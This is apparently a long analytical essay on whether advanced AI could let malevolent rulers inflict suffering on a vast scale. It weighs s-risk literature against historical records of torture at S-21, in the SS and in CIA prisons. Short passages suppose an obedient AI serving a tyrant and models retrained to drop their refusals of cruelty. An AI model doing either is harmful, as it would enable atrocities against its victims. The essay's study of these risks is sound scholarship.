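# Could AI make deliberate mass torture possible? Malevolent actors, their motives and their limits

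## The question, its terms and the argument in outline

In the study of humanity's long-term future, suffering risks, or s-risks, are possible futures with far more suffering than people and animals have endured on Earth so far. Much of the writing on the subject deals with suffering as a side effect, for instance of an economy that runs on minds nobody cares about. A smaller group of authors asks whether someone might use advanced artificial intelligence to cause it on purpose.

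Past torturers were limited because victims died, guards and clerks had to cooperate, and word got out. An AI system that never refuses an order, used on victims who cannot die, might remove such limits. How much this matters depends on whether the worst torturers wanted to do more than they could. If they did, their successors might do far more with AI; otherwise, AI would mostly let them do the same things more easily.

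### Suffering risks and their kinds

Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, define an s-risk as the risk of an outcome with severe suffering "vastly exceeding all suffering that has existed on Earth so far". People kill about 70 billion land animals a year for meat, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks*. Even so, Baumann (2018), in *A typology of s-risks*, holds that animal farming does not qualify as an s-risk, and that an s-risk would have to exceed current suffering by several orders of magnitude.

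Numbers that large usually come from counting digital minds, which run on computers. These could be emulated human brains or AIs, if such things can have experiences, which many philosophers doubt. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that a single star could support 10^25 minds. One trillionth of that is ten trillion, more than a thousand times the present human population. The estimate is a theoretical ceiling, not a forecast, but it explains why a few cruel people could matter so much. In a population that large, even a tiny fraction is a vast number of minds, so a future can be good for nearly everyone in it and still contain more misery than all of history.

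Baumann sorts s-risks by how they would come about. Incidental suffering is a by-product of other aims. Agential suffering is intended by an agent. Natural suffering arises without any powerful agent, as when wild animals starve or fall ill, and it would amount to an s-risk if such lives were common on many planets. If human settlers carried wildlife to other planets and the animals suffered there, Baumann would call that suffering incidental, because the settlers' actions would have caused it.

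### Four relations to another's suffering

The agential kind involves people with very different aims. Baumann's examples include sadism, hatred of an outgroup, revenge, and wartime threats meant to force the other side to yield. It is useful to distinguish these people by what would make them stop.

Someone with an intrinsic motive wants another person to suffer as an end in itself. A jailer with this motive might hurt a prisoner he has no use for and no quarrel with, and nothing the prisoner says or does would give the jailer a reason to stop. A retributive motive is also intrinsic, but it depends on the belief that the victim deserves to suffer. A citizen may want a murderer to suffer in prison more than deterrence or rehabilitation would require, but proof that the prisoner is innocent ought to end that wish. Someone with an instrumental motive wants the suffering as a means to something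 else. An interrogator who wants a confession has no further reason to inflict pain once he gets one.

In the fourth relation, the pain is a by-product. The agent wants something else, and the pain does not help to achieve it. A factory farmer, for example, would presumably be as content to sell meat grown from cells if it cost less. Sotala and Gloor discuss an essay by West, who argues on these grounds that people are generally "not evil, just lazy", and that better technology will therefore tend to remove suffering. This is a good argument about by-products, but it does not apply to a person who wants the suffering itself.

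Some cases are borderline. Baumann imagines future games whose simulated characters can really feel pain, as do Sotala and Gloor. Baumann classifies the games as a source of incidental suffering, while Sotala and Gloor class them as technologies that enable cruelty. Either may be right, depending on the player. A player wants suffering if they would feel cheated by characters that feel nothing, but not if they would enjoy the game just as much.

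The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on s-risks, believes that a preference for indiscriminate suffering is rare among humans but that the feeling that wrongdoers deserve to suffer is common.

### Sadism, spite, callousness and malevolence

In psychology, sadism means enjoying the suffering of others. Some writers on s-risks use the word more loosely, for any intrinsic preference that others suffer. A person can have one without the other. A man may want his enemy to suffer but take no pleasure in it when it happens, and someone who laughs at a cruel video may have no wish to make such a thing happen. It is best to keep "sadism" for the psychological sense, which experiments and questionnaires try to measure, and to call the wish itself an intrinsic motive.

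Spite is the wish to frustrate another's preferences, often to one's own detriment. A spiteful person need not want the other to suffer. A man who outbids his neighbour for a field he will never use, just so the neighbour can't have it, gets what he wanted even if the neighbour soon forgets about it. Callousness is a lack of concern for others. A callous person will cause great suffering for a small gain, but has no reason to cause more than the gain requires.

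Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, group several of these traits under the term "malevolence". They start from what psychologists call the Dark Tetrad: Machiavellianism (manipulating others for one's own ends), narcissism, psychopathy (which includes callousness and a lack of guilt) and sadism. A malevolent actor is someone who has at least some of these traits to a high degree. The traits tend to occur together and vary by degree. Mild forms are common; many people, for example, enjoy a political opponent's harmless mishap.

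A ruler can qualify as malevolent on narcissism and Machiavellianism alone, without enjoying other people's pain. Evidence that malevolent people have ruled countries therefore does not show that they wanted suffering for its own sake. Ideological fanaticism is distinct from malevolence and combines absolute certainty, a division of people into good and evil, and a readiness to use any means. A fanatic may have none of the dark traits and still believe that millions deserve to suffer.

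### What the law calls torture

International law defines torture partly by motive. Article 1 of the United Nations' *Convention against Torture and Other Cruel, Inhuman or Degrading Treatment or Punishment*, which the General Assembly adopted in 1984, defines torture as severe physical or mental pain or suffering that someone inflicts intentionally and for a purpose. It lists "such purposes as" obtaining information or a confession, punishing the victim, and intimidating or coercing the victim or a third person, and it adds any reason based on discrimination. A public official must also inflict the pain, instigate it, consent to it or acquiesce in it. The definition excludes pain that comes only from lawful sanctions.

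Intent and purpose are separate requirements for torture. Hathaway, Nowlan and Spiegel (2012), in *Tortured Reasoning*, repeat an example from a UN expert. If prison officials forget a detainee and he suffers severely from hunger, they have violated his rights but have not tortured him, because they did not intend his pain. If they withhold food to make him talk, they have tortured him. The pain does not have to be the torturer's ultimate goal. In a 2002 memo, US Justice Department lawyers had argued that causing severe pain must be "the defendant's precise objective". On that reading, only someone who wanted the pain itself would be guilty of torture, and an interrogator who wanted only information would not. The government later withdrew the memo, and Hathaway and colleagues reject its reasoning.

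The convention's definition of torture does not clearly cover cruelty for its own sake, such as that of a jailer who simply wants someone in pain. Rodley (2002), who represented Amnesty International while governments drafted the convention, observes in *The Definition(s) of Torture in International Law* that the purposes listed in the convention are those of a state or another organised body that holds power. The clause on discrimination does cover a policeman who hurts members of a minority because he hates them, and the clause on punishment covers one who believes he is punishing the guilty.

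Lawyers have found some room in the definition of torture for someone who inflicts pain for pleasure. The words "such purposes as" introduce examples rather than a complete list, and the Association for the Prevention of Torture's *The Definition of Torture* (2001) reports that experts at a seminar wanted purpose to remain an open concept. A tribunal ruling in a digest by the Case Matrix Network adds that the forbidden purpose need not be the "predominant or sole purpose", so an interrogator who enjoys his work is still a torturer.

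The 1998 statute of the International Criminal Court goes further and drops the purpose requirement for torture as a crime against humanity. According to a Canadian delegate whom Rodley interviewed, one reason was a fear that a list of purposes would leave out sadistic ones. A legal commentary accordingly took the crime to include "merely sadistic" pain. Rodley disputes this, arguing that private cruelty for personal ends is not a concern of international law.

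These rules limit what court records can show about motive. Hathaway and colleagues report that, according to the UN committee that monitors the convention, a finding of intent and purpose involves no "subjective inquiry into the motivations of the perpetrators". Judges infer both from the circumstances. A finding of torture under the convention establishes that an official caused severe pain and that the act served a forbidden purpose. The judges don't need to decide whether the torturer enjoyed it or would have continued without a purpose. If such records seldom mention cruelty for its own sake, that is only weak evidence that it was absent.

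### How the idea arose

Early writers on the dangers of AI said little about cruelty. *The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016), a report for policy makers on the debate about superhuman AI, concludes that "the risks of AI arise from indifference, not malevolence". Eden found that nearly all serious authors rejected the robot uprisings shown in films. They saw no reason why a machine should spontaneously acquire human hatreds, and expected harm from a system that pursued some other goal without regard for people. This is a reasonable view of machines acting on their own, but it doesn't address what a person might use an obedient machine to do.

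The worst outcome in most of this literature was extinction. Sotala and Gloor point out that the philosopher Nick Bostrom's chart of risks included a category for "hellish" severity, beyond death, but no concrete outcome in it, and they set out to fill the gap. They argue that just as a person can suffer a fate worse than death, a civilisation may suffer one worse than extinction. In most of the scenarios they describe, the suffering still results from indifference, but in a short section on cruelty they imagine societies that keep criminals alive indefinitely to go on punishing them, or keep slaves whose injuries can always be healed.

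Sotala and Gloor are not quite consistent about whether anyone would want mass torture. In setting out the case for optimism, they write that "no one intrinsically wants things to go badly". Two pages later they cite one of the Columbine school shooters, who wrote at length about wanting to torture people, and Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that tortured dissenters. These examples refute the general statement, but they don't show how many such people there are, and the cult may have used torture as a means of keeping members obedient.

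Parallel work on "agential risks" also considers motive and means together. The chapter *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* describes these as the risks that arise when agents willing to destroy the world acquire the technology to do it. The argument has the same structure as the one about mass torture, but the aim is nearly the opposite, since someone who wants everyone dead would not want to keep victims alive forever.

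Althaus and Baumann shifted the focus to the malevolent person. They ask the reader to imagine Hitler or Stalin with an aligned AI of at least human-level ability and the technology to escape death by uploading minds. The AI is intent-aligned, meaning it does what its controller wants, whether or not that is good. The result would be lock-in, where nobody can change the values or the rule of those in power any longer, and nobody could restrain any sadism the ruler had. In this scenario, the technical success that most AI safety researchers are working towards makes the outcome worse. The Center on Long-Term Risk likewise says that a possible drawback of alignment research is that progress could help malevolent actors control a powerful technology.

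Althaus and Baumann say the link between malevolent leaders and wider risk factors, such as war and corruption, is fairly weakly supported. They also acknowledge that historians may see dark traits more readily in leaders who did great harm. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, weighs astronomical suffering against extinction and personal disasters, partly because measures against one may make another more likely.

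### The argument and the evidence for each step

Put as briefly as possible, the argument has four premises.

1. Some people want others to suffer for its own sake.
2. Limits of means, not of desire, kept their harm small.
3. Advanced AI could remove those limits.
4. Such people could come to control it.

"Small" in the second premise means small relative to an s-risk, although the harm Stalin caused was not small by ordinary standards. If all four premises hold, deliberate suffering on the scale of an s-risk is possible. The argument doesn't establish how probable it is, because the last two premises are only about what "could" happen.

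Laboratory experiments provide the most direct evidence on the first premise, since a researcher can offer people the chance to hurt someone when they gain nothing by it. Surveys indicate roughly how many people say they want others to suffer. The records of torturing regimes concern the people most relevant to the argument, but their motives are harder to identify because orders, fear and ambition are nearly always present too. A weaker form of the premise, in which the motive is retribution, would support much of the same argument. Retributive motives are far more common than indiscriminate ones, and a ruler who believes that a whole class of people deserves endless punishment does not need to be a sadist. Purely instrumental motives support the argument less, because a ruler whose power is complete and permanent has no confessions left to extract and little need to frighten anyone.

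The second premise is about what people would have done with better means, which historical records cannot fully settle. Historians can establish why torture ended in particular cases, such as the victim's death, a shortage of willing staff, the cost, the risk of exposure, or the torturers having got what they wanted. Present-day crime allows something closer to a test, because we can see whether offenders commit more of a particular form of cruelty where technology has already made it cheaper or safer for them.

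Some of the evidence on the third premise comes from tests of whether current AI models will take part in cruelty when asked. A model that refuses is a new limit, much like a guard who will not cooperate, but whoever controls the model may be able to train it to comply. The rest of the case for this premise is theoretical, especially where it relies on digital minds that can suffer.

Part of the support for the fourth is historical, since people with very high levels of dark traits have taken control of states. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that those who want others to suffer may also be unusually good at manipulation and unusually drawn to power. It infers this from correlations between personality traits, and nobody has observed it in people who control advanced AI. Widespread cruelty could also happen without a dictator or anyone seizing power. Sotala and Gloor consider an AI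 whose makers tell it to give every living person a planet or a galaxy, with no rules about what happens there. They think this would "practically guarantee" widespread cruelty by some of the new owners.

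## What the records of torturing regimes show about motive

A state that tortures on a large scale has to tell its staff when to start and when to stop. Surviving instructions are better evidence of the torture's purpose than anything an official says later at his trial. A particularly detailed set comes from Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge, a communist movement that ruled from April 1975 to January 1979. Roughly two million of the country's eight million people died in those years.

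### Torture for a document

S-21 was the movement's secret security prison in Phnom Penh. Kaing Guek Eav, a former mathematics teacher who took the revolutionary name Duch, ran it from March 1976. More than 12,000 people entered it, and his staff killed almost all of them, many after torturing them into confessing. *Man or Monster?* (Hinton, 2016) follows Duch's trial three decades later and examines a notebook that unidentified staff kept at his training lectures from 1976. English-speaking scholars often call the notebook the "Torture Manual", although its Khmer title is closer to "Statistics List".

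According to the notebook, interrogators cause pain so that prisoners will answer quickly, and torture "is not done for fun" or to let off steam. Staff were to begin with what Duch called politics, a mixture of persuasion, threats and false hope, and use torture as a supplement. They were not to let a prisoner die under interrogation, because the party would then lose a document. This motive is instrumental by the test of what would make the torturer stop, since Duch wanted confessions and restricted violence where it put a confession at risk.

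The restriction did little for the prisoners. The party took arrest as proof of guilt, and Duch told his staff not to hesitate even if the prisoner was their own brother or sister. Interrogators were to treat any denial of betrayal as a trick. Duch also taught that no enemy had ever confessed the first time, and that torture was unavoidable and varied only in amount. An innocent person therefore could not end the pain by telling the truth, and had to invent a confession that satisfied whoever read it.

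Getting a confession that Duch would accept could take months. Prak Khan, a former interrogator, told Hinton about a young woman who agreed to confess as soon as he frightened her. She could not write, so he wrote much of the confession himself. Duch rejected seven or eight drafts because the story was not yet "clear", and Prak Khan went on questioning her for perhaps three months.

Another interrogator, Lach Mean, described the same procedure to the Extraordinary Chambers in the Courts of Cambodia (ECCC), the tribunal of Cambodian and foreign judges that tried Duch. According to The Cambodia Daily's *Former Interrogator Tells Tribunal of Conditions*, his instructions were to continue until he had a confession. Prisoners who held out went back to their cells for two or three months and then faced a stricter team. According to the charges in a later case, listed in the ECCC's *S-21 Security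 Centre*, interrogators hurt prisoners more when they did not get the confession they expected, and rejected any confession that named no other traitor. These are allegations, but they are consistent with the notebook.

Instrumental torture can stop once the interrogator has his answer, so its purpose limits it only if the victim can give that answer. Interrogators at S-21 demanded orderly accounts of an invented conspiracy, with names, from people who mostly had no conspiracy to describe. A purely instrumental motive was enough to produce months of suffering per person.

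The file on Ke Kim Huot shows how the staff recorded this work. He had been Duch's teacher and had risen to head a Khmer Rouge sector before his arrest on 13 July 1977. A report of 22 July, which Hinton quotes, covers four rounds of torture in four days. After the first, the interrogators wrote that the results were "zero". They recorded his health, his curses and the little he had admitted, noted that medics were treating him, and urgently asked for instructions. His interrogation continued into April 1978. In the report, the interrogators seem to be failing at a task and worried about it. They show no sign of enjoyment, though one would hardly expect any in a report to a superior.

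Stalin's Great Terror followed a similar pattern forty years earlier. The Soviet secret police tortured hundreds of thousands of people until they confessed to fictitious treason, and then executed them. In *Voices from S-21*, a history of the prison, Chandler likens the Khmer Rouge executions to the Moscow show trials of the 1930s. A confession to an invented crime is worthless as intelligence, but it makes the arrest look justified and provides the names of more people to arrest.

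At S-21, as in the Terror, execution followed soon after the confession was complete. Someone whose aim was the prisoners' suffering would have had a reason to keep them alive. This timing is probably the best evidence that the people who designed these systems used pain as a means to an end.

### Cruelty beyond the instructions

A rule against torturing for fun suggests that somebody was doing it, or that Duch expected somebody to. In his lectures, he complained that interrogators "mostly fall into torture" instead of using politics, gave torture more weight than policy, and lost their tempers. He also reproached them for laughing happily when a prisoner gave exactly the answer they wanted. At his trial, according to the Cambodia Tribunal Monitor's *Duch Focused on the Ends, Not the Means* (2009), he admitted that only one interrogator had followed the method of trying verbal threats first,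 while the others had used torture from the start.

This doesn't show that nearly all of them were sadists. Duch testified that interrogators competed for results, and in his notes he warned them against being greedy for a quick confession, which suggests that haste explains a good deal of the violence. The laughter in the notebook followed an answer, and men under pressure to get answers would be relieved to get one. Some staff also seem to have lacked the interest in the work that people who badly wanted to see others suffer would presumably have had. Duch opened his notes by urging them not to fall asleep during interrogations, and he complained of staff who watched the clock, kept irregular hours or wandered off and left prisoners unattended.

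Some of the abuse had little to do with obtaining confessions. The ECCC's *Judgement* (2010) found that interrogators went well beyond the four forms of violence Duch permitted. Duch said he told them to stop when he learned of it, but he did not punish the interrogator who degraded Ke Kim Huot in a way his rules forbade. The judges also found that an interrogator raped a woman, another of Duch's former teachers, during questioning. Duch moved the man to other prisoners and formed a team of female interrogators, but nobody imposed any further penalty. The judges found a second rape allegation unproven.

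According to Hinton, interrogators sexually abused both male and female prisoners. The notebook contains criticism of staff who questioned women about their sexual conduct to satisfy their own desires instead of asking about politics. These men were plainly pursuing something for themselves, but the records seldom show whether a rapist wanted the victim's pain, power over her, or sex regardless of what she felt. Prak Khan, who terrified the young woman whose confession he wrote, said that he had fallen in love with her, pitied her and did not violate her.

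A few prisoners survived for a time because they had useful skills, among them the painters Vann Nath and Bou Meng, whose work Duch regularly came to look at. According to the judgement, Vann Nath once saw Duch force Bou Meng to fight another detainee. No interrogation was under way, and the judgement gives no reason for the fight. Duch may have meant it as discipline, but it looks more like cruelty for amusement than anything else in his record, and it is hard to reconcile with his picture of himself as an official who cared only about results.

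Humiliation is also weak evidence of an intrinsic motive. Interrogators at S-21 made prisoners pay homage to images of dogs with the heads of Ho Chi Minh and Lyndon B. Johnson, which caused severe distress in Cambodian culture. Duch admitted to the court that he had encouraged this because he considered it very effective in obtaining confessions. Degradation may also help the staff do their work. Chandler argues, from S-21 and several other atrocities, that systematically devaluing victims and turning them into "others" made it easier to mistreat and kill them. If so, a regime has practical reasons for cruelty that seems to achieve nothing, even towards victims it is about to kill.

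### The SS and the wrong kind of cruelty

Nazi Germany aimed to kill the Jews, and the killers usually had no confessions to extract, so any suffering they added needs some other explanation. One SS court had to consider this question directly.

Max Täubner, an SS second lieutenant, and his men murdered thousands of Jewish civilians in the occupied Soviet Union, without orders and with particular savagery. *Unworthy Behavior* (Büchler 2003) describes his case as the only known one in which an SS officer was punished for killing Jews. The Holocaust History Project's *The Supreme SS and Police Court summarily states the Nazi policy* reproduces parts of the verdict of 24 May 1943. The judges declared that the Jews had to be exterminated, that none of those killed was any great loss, and that Täubner would not be punished for the killings as such. They also excused him for assuming that he had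 the authority to take part.

The court condemned the manner of the killings. It said Täubner had committed cruelties "unworthy of a German man and an SS-officer" and had let his men behave like "a savage horde". He had also taken photographs, had them developed in ordinary shops and shown them to his wife and friends. The court treated this as disobedience and a danger to the security of the Reich.

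Büchler argues that the risk of publicity and embarrassment was at the core of the case, and that the killings might have gone unimpeded if the perpetrators had not boasted and sent pictures home. On its face, the verdict shows an institution that wanted people dead but disapproved of hurting them more than the killing required. The court's treatment of Täubner's subordinates supports Büchler's reading. One of them had stood out for his brutality in the murder of small children, yet the court called his guilt and that of three others slight because they had acted on Täubner's orders, and it dismissed the case against them. Judges who cared about what the victims went through would probably not have done so.

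In a confession case, an ordinary German court convicted a policeman named Klinzmann of brutality for beating a farm worker who was facing a death sentence. The judge gave him a few months in prison. Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, protested against the sentence, according to an account in the Mazal Library. The SS leadership could evidently tolerate brutality that served the police, but Täubner's cruelty was of no use to anyone and had produced incriminating photographs.

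The court found that "real hatred of the Jews" had driven Täubner. He had pleaded that his excesses were retaliation for the pain that Jews had caused the German people, and the judges rejected this as a justification. If the plea was sincere, his motive was retributive, but he had a strong reason to make it whatever his motive was. *Anatomie des SS-Staates* (Buchheim, Broszat and colleagues, 1967), a set of expert reports for the Auschwitz trial in Frankfurt, explains that the SS regarded the murder of Jews as necessary and lawful so long as it involved no sadism or indiscipline. An SS man in court was therefore much better off if the judges believed he had acted from hatred rather than for pleasure.

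In his part of the same reports, Hans Buchheim categorically rejects the defence that cruelty was a matter of orders, saying that nobody was compelled to commit cruelties beyond the killings themselves. Himmler often insisted that the men who carried out this "very heavy task" must remain decent, and in June 1943 the Supreme SS and Police Court made the leader of a shooting squad responsible for seeing that his men did not become brutalised. But a man could also distinguish himself by treating victims and prisoners roughly, and some superiors would applaud, provided that his cruelty seemed to come from a violent loathing of Jews and enemies of the state.

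The additional cruelty was therefore in some sense voluntary, which brings it closer to an intrinsic motive than anything in Duch's lecture notes. But a man who feigns hatred to win his superiors' approval is using his victims' pain to advance his career, and from the outside his behaviour looks the same as that of a man who enjoys cruelty.

Buchheim illustrates the point with an SS man he calls P., who was responsible for the daily roll calls at Auschwitz. Rudolf Höss, the camp's commandant, wrote that P. was mainly to blame for the savage mistreatment of prisoners there. According to Höss, P. could have prevented most of it but wanted it to indulge his lust for power. Elsewhere in the same notes, Höss wrote that he had often watched P. at executions and never saw the slightest stirring of an urge, or any trace of sadism at the gas chambers. He described P. as killing calmly, without haste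 and with a fixed expression, and said that P., unlike the others, never came to him to unburden himself.

Both descriptions may be accurate, since a man can enjoy having prisoners at his mercy and feel nothing when he shoots them. If so, P. wanted domination, and made prisoners suffer either to exercise it or to prove he had it. Höss doesn't say whether obedience alone would have satisfied P., which is what we would need to know. Höss also had a reason to blame a subordinate, because he was explaining how atrocities had come about in a camp he commanded.

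Senior officials' letters are colder. In May 1942 Arthur Greiser, who governed an annexed part of Poland, asked Himmler for permission to kill 20,000 to 25,000 Poles with open tuberculosis. Himmler replied in July that he had no objection where the disease was incurable, and asked that it be done as inconspicuously as possible. In November Kurt Blome, a party health official, raised doubts. He agreed that killing the patients was the simplest solution but thought it could not be kept secret and would help enemy propaganda. His letter, which Buchheim quotes at length, mentions the relief of suffering only once, as a traditional idea of the doctor's duty that the enemy could exploit. The officials in this exchange wanted to get rid of the patients but not to make them suffer, and they treated every other consideration as political.

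Other parts of the Nazi system did use suffering deliberately. The security police withheld news of prisoners from their families because Hitler had ordered that the relatives be made anxious. The motive was again instrumental, since the aim was to create fear among the families.

### Profit, labour and medical use

Some of the worst suffering in these regimes was not inflicted to interrogate, punish or threaten anyone. S-21's medical staff drew blood from detainees for soldiers wounded in the fighting with Vietnam. Duch first told the court that he had not known of this, and later that his superior, Son Sen, had ordered it. The prison also ran a labour camp, S-24, where detainees dug canals and grew rice for long hours on too little food, and sometimes pulled ploughs in place of animals. A woman who had been there testified that most of the children died of hunger and disease.

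The people responsible wanted the blood and the rice, and would have lost nothing if the prisoners had felt no pain. But the categories overlap even here. The ECCC records that the regime also saw the labour at S-24 as punishment and as "tempering", a way to re-educate people it suspected. The hardship was therefore intended, at least for those whom the party hoped to reform.

The medical experiments in Nazi camps are a comparable case. Birkbeck's *War experiments* describes how the SS approved experiments on prisoners to find treatments for soldiers as German losses grew. At Dachau, an ambitious air force doctor, Sigmund Rascher, studied the effects of cold water to help pilots who crashed at sea. Most of the experiments proved pointless and only caused suffering. Himmler believed in them, followed Rascher's reports closely and came to watch in November 1942. A leader who thought the results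 vital to the war had an ordinary reason to visit, so the visit alone does not show that he enjoyed the suffering.

In the Congo Free State, which King Leopold II of Belgium ruled as his private possession, the main motive was greed. The colony's agents used terror to make people work, and racism made it easier for them to disregard their actions. Leopold stood to gain from the rubber and ivory, and nothing suggests that he would have paid for suffering that yielded neither. His record supports West's claim, discussed earlier, that people are more often lazy than evil, but it also shows that this tendency offers little protection while cruelty remains the easiest way to get what someone wants.

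### Whether Stalin, Mao and Hitler enjoyed it

Most of the people in these records were following someone else's policy, but the argument about AI is mainly about the leader who sets the policy. Althaus and Baumann cite evidence that the three most destructive dictators of the twentieth century took a personal interest in torture, and that two of them enjoyed it. These claims vary considerably in strength.

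Stalin reportedly gave detailed instructions on how to torture his victims and ordered their loved ones to watch. The claim comes from a 2002 article on tyrants' psychology by the political scientist Betty Glad, so the evidence here is second-hand. Even if the account is correct, it does not help much in deciding whether Stalin was a sadist or a man who wanted confessions and fear and had no scruples about how he got them, because one would expect both orders from either. Stalin's police were producing confessions, and a ruler who supervised everything might well supervise that. Making a relative watch puts pressure on the prisoner and frightens the relative.

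Jung Chang and Jon Halliday claim in their biography of Mao that he enjoyed watching torture and imitating what the victims went through. The book is very hostile to him, and specialists on China have criticised its handling of sources. If he did enjoy such scenes, he was sadistic in the psychological sense, but that doesn't show that he had people tortured for his own pleasure. His campaigns had political aims, and he could have enjoyed violence that he would have ordered anyway.

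After the failed attempt on Hitler's life in July 1944, his government hanged the plotters in a way meant to make them die slowly, and filmed their deaths. Glad's article is again the source for the claim that Hitler specifically ordered this. The evidence that he enjoyed it is a single remark by Albert Speer, his armaments minister, that Hitler "loved the film and had it shown over and over again". Althaus and Baumann take the remark from John Toland's 1976 biography of Hitler, published more than thirty years after the executions.

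Speer's claim that Hitler watched the film repeatedly deserves little weight. Speer had belonged to Hitler's inner circle and served twenty years in prison for his part in the regime, and he had an obvious interest in distancing himself from Hitler's cruelty. The remark as quoted also leaves out how he knew. It would be much stronger evidence if he had described a particular showing, with a date and the names of others who were there.

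The executions are more informative, if Glad is right about the instructions. A ruler who only wants to be rid of his enemies does not need them to die slowly. Deterrence might explain the slow deaths, since the film could warn other officers, but revenge is the more natural explanation because the plotters had tried to kill Hitler. If so, he wanted these men to suffer for what they had done. It would not follow that he wanted anyone else to suffer without a reason, though he did believe that whole peoples were guilty.

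The hindsight that Althaus and Baumann acknowledge affects all three cases, because people easily believe anecdotes about a mass murderer's cruelty and are likely to repeat them. Hitler probably wanted the plotters to suffer, and Mao may have enjoyed watching torture, but the evidence about Stalin fits a purely instrumental motive almost as well as a sadistic one.

### Witnesses with something to hide

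Nearly everyone who could speak from experience about motive at S-21 was either dead or implicated. Duch had a good reason to describe torture as a technique, because it made him a functionary who had done what the party required and made the worst abuses violations of his rules. He told the court that he had once tried to leave the security service. In excerpts from *The Master of Confessions*, a book on his trial, he claimed to have asked for a transfer to the Ministry of Industry, but answered with a proverb when the court asked him to elaborate. He also said that the rape of his former teacher had shocked and angered him, and that he had hidden his feelings for fear of seeming disloyal. His account of his feelings may be true, but nobody can check it. He reported the rape and reassigned the man responsible.

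The notebook is stronger evidence because Duch's staff wrote it for their own use, decades before any trial. In it he tells interrogators not to torture for fun, when he had nobody outside the prison to impress. But his instructions don't establish the interrogators' own motives. They don't establish his either, since a commander who values documents will forbid torture for pleasure whether or not he enjoys it himself.

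Prosecutors have to prove that torture served a purpose, not that anyone enjoyed it. The indictment against Duch stated that the interrogation methods were designed "for the specific purpose of obtaining information or extracting confessions". The evidence supports this, but the prosecution also needed to show it. Official papers have a similar bias because they record orders, results and complaints, but not usually whether guards enjoyed their work. Court files and archives therefore tend to understate cruelty for its own sake, while biographies of dictators probably overstate it.

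Fear also makes the torturers' motives harder to judge. The Phnom Penh Post's *S-21's youthful guards tell their story* reports former staff recalling that everyone looked for faults in everyone else and that a mistake often meant death. According to the charges in the later case, 156 members of S-21's own staff became prisoners there. The ECCC adds that if a prisoner escaped or died before interrogation, the prison's leaders could treat the person responsible as a traitor. An interrogator in that position had to produce a confession to stay alive. Whatever one thinks of his guilt, we can infer little from his violence about what he would have done in safety.

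But fear is also the excuse a willing torturer would give. The essay *Pol Pot's Secret Prison* recounts a long conversation with a former interrogator whose story closely matches Prak Khan's. He had tortured more than fifty people, some for months, and insisted throughout that he had to. He said the first time was hard and then it became easier. He also said he had believed the charges against the young woman, including the claim that she had sabotaged the hospital where she worked. When asked at the tribunal in 2009 whether he had regarded the prisoners as animals, he said he would prefer not to answer. The essay takes this as a sign that he was a true believer who had served the revolution willingly, and concludes that he tortured partly because he wanted to. But the essay describes a wish to destroy the revolution's enemies, and does not establish that he wanted them to be in pain.

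## What stopped past torturers: death, staff, cost and exposure

The second premise of the argument is that past torturers did less harm than they wanted to because they lacked the means. A limit supports this premise only if it stopped someone who wanted to do more harm. An interrogator may have met such a limit if he stopped because his prisoner died, but not if he stopped because he had his confession.

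### Death and the doctors

When a prisoner at S-21 died under interrogation, the party lost a confession. The CIA had a similar worry in the secret prisons it set up after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Committee Study of the Central Intelligence Agency's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014) covers 119 known detainees, whom the agency held in the hope of learning about further attacks. According to PBS's *CIA medics monitored brutal interrogation tactics*, the agency's medical office advised government lawyers on how far interrogators could go before they caused lasting pain or endangered a life.

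CIA medical teams watched almost every step, and Business Standard's *CIA medics aided, complained about tactics* reports that they intervened only to keep a detainee fit for the next round. Business Insider's *How Scientists And Doctors Enabled The CIA Torture Program* quotes a cable in which officers explained why they were worried about the failing eyesight of one man, who later lost an eye: "We have a lot riding upon his ability to see."

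Military doctors behaved in much the same way. The review *Advancing Medical Professionalism in US Military Detainee Treatment* says they intervened to allow torture to continue. *Neglect of Medical Evidence of Torture in Guantánamo Bay*, a study of detainees' medical records and case files, concludes that the medical monitors must have known how severe and prolonged the pain was. The study covers only cases on which its authors had been consultants, so it can't show how common this was.

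Physicians for Human Rights' *Doing Harm* points out that doctors have a duty to prevent and report torture. A few CIA medics did object, but in 2005 their office still held that the programme had "effectively avoided severe physical pain and suffering".

Interrogators put questioning ahead of the prisoner's health. The CIA told its staff that questioning Abu Zubaydah, its first detainee, took precedence over his medical care, and a bullet wound from his capture got worse. The Senate Intelligence Committee found at least two other cases in which interrogators continued after medics warned that this could aggravate an injury.

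In November 2002 a detainee died, probably of cold, at a CIA site run by a junior officer with no relevant experience. The CIA told its own inspector general about the programme only after this death, when it had already held at least 22 people. The agency's director issued formal guidelines on interrogation and confinement in January 2003. The death evidently harmed the agency beyond the loss of information, because it brought in people who asked questions. At Abu Ghraib, an American prison in Iraq, medical personnel falsified death certificates, according to *The World Medical Association*, presumably because they expected to have to explain the deaths.

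Syrian officials seem not to have worried about detainees dying. A state that has plenty of prisoners and answers to nobody loses little when one dies. Survivors quoted in *The Syrian regime’s apparatus for systemic torture* saw guards kill detainees and saw the bodies of people who had died under torture. Guards withheld one man's daily medicine, and staff in military hospitals abused patients. One woman had to watch the killing of her best friend as part of her interrogation, so even this death may have served a purpose.

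The risk that a prisoner would die limited how much pain an interrogator could cause in a given week, and doctors raised that limit. Death less often determined when the torture ended, which at S-21 usually depended on the confession.

### The men who stepped out at Józefów

Large-scale cruelty has always needed many people to carry it out, and some of them may refuse. The best-documented test of this involves killing rather than torture. Browning (1991) reconstructs it in *One Day in Jozefow* from the interrogations of 210 former members of Reserve Police Battalion 101, a German unit of about 500 men. Most were working-class men from Hamburg, too old for front-line service, and about a quarter belonged to the Nazi Party.

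On 13 July 1942 their commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, assembled them at the Polish village of Józefów. Close to tears, he told them to send the young Jewish men to a labour camp and shoot the other Jews, about 1,500 women, children and old people. He said that any of the older men who did not feel up to it could step out. One man did. His captain began to berate him, but Trapp told the captain to be quiet, and ten or twelve others stepped out too. A lieutenant had refused the day before and received a different assignment.

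More men dropped out as the day went on. Some asked a sergeant for guard duty, and others stayed near the trucks and tried to look busy. Officers excused several who shot one or a few people and then could not continue. Most of the men carried on until dusk. Browning concludes that Trapp's offer "did not matter", because the battalion killed the people it had orders to kill.

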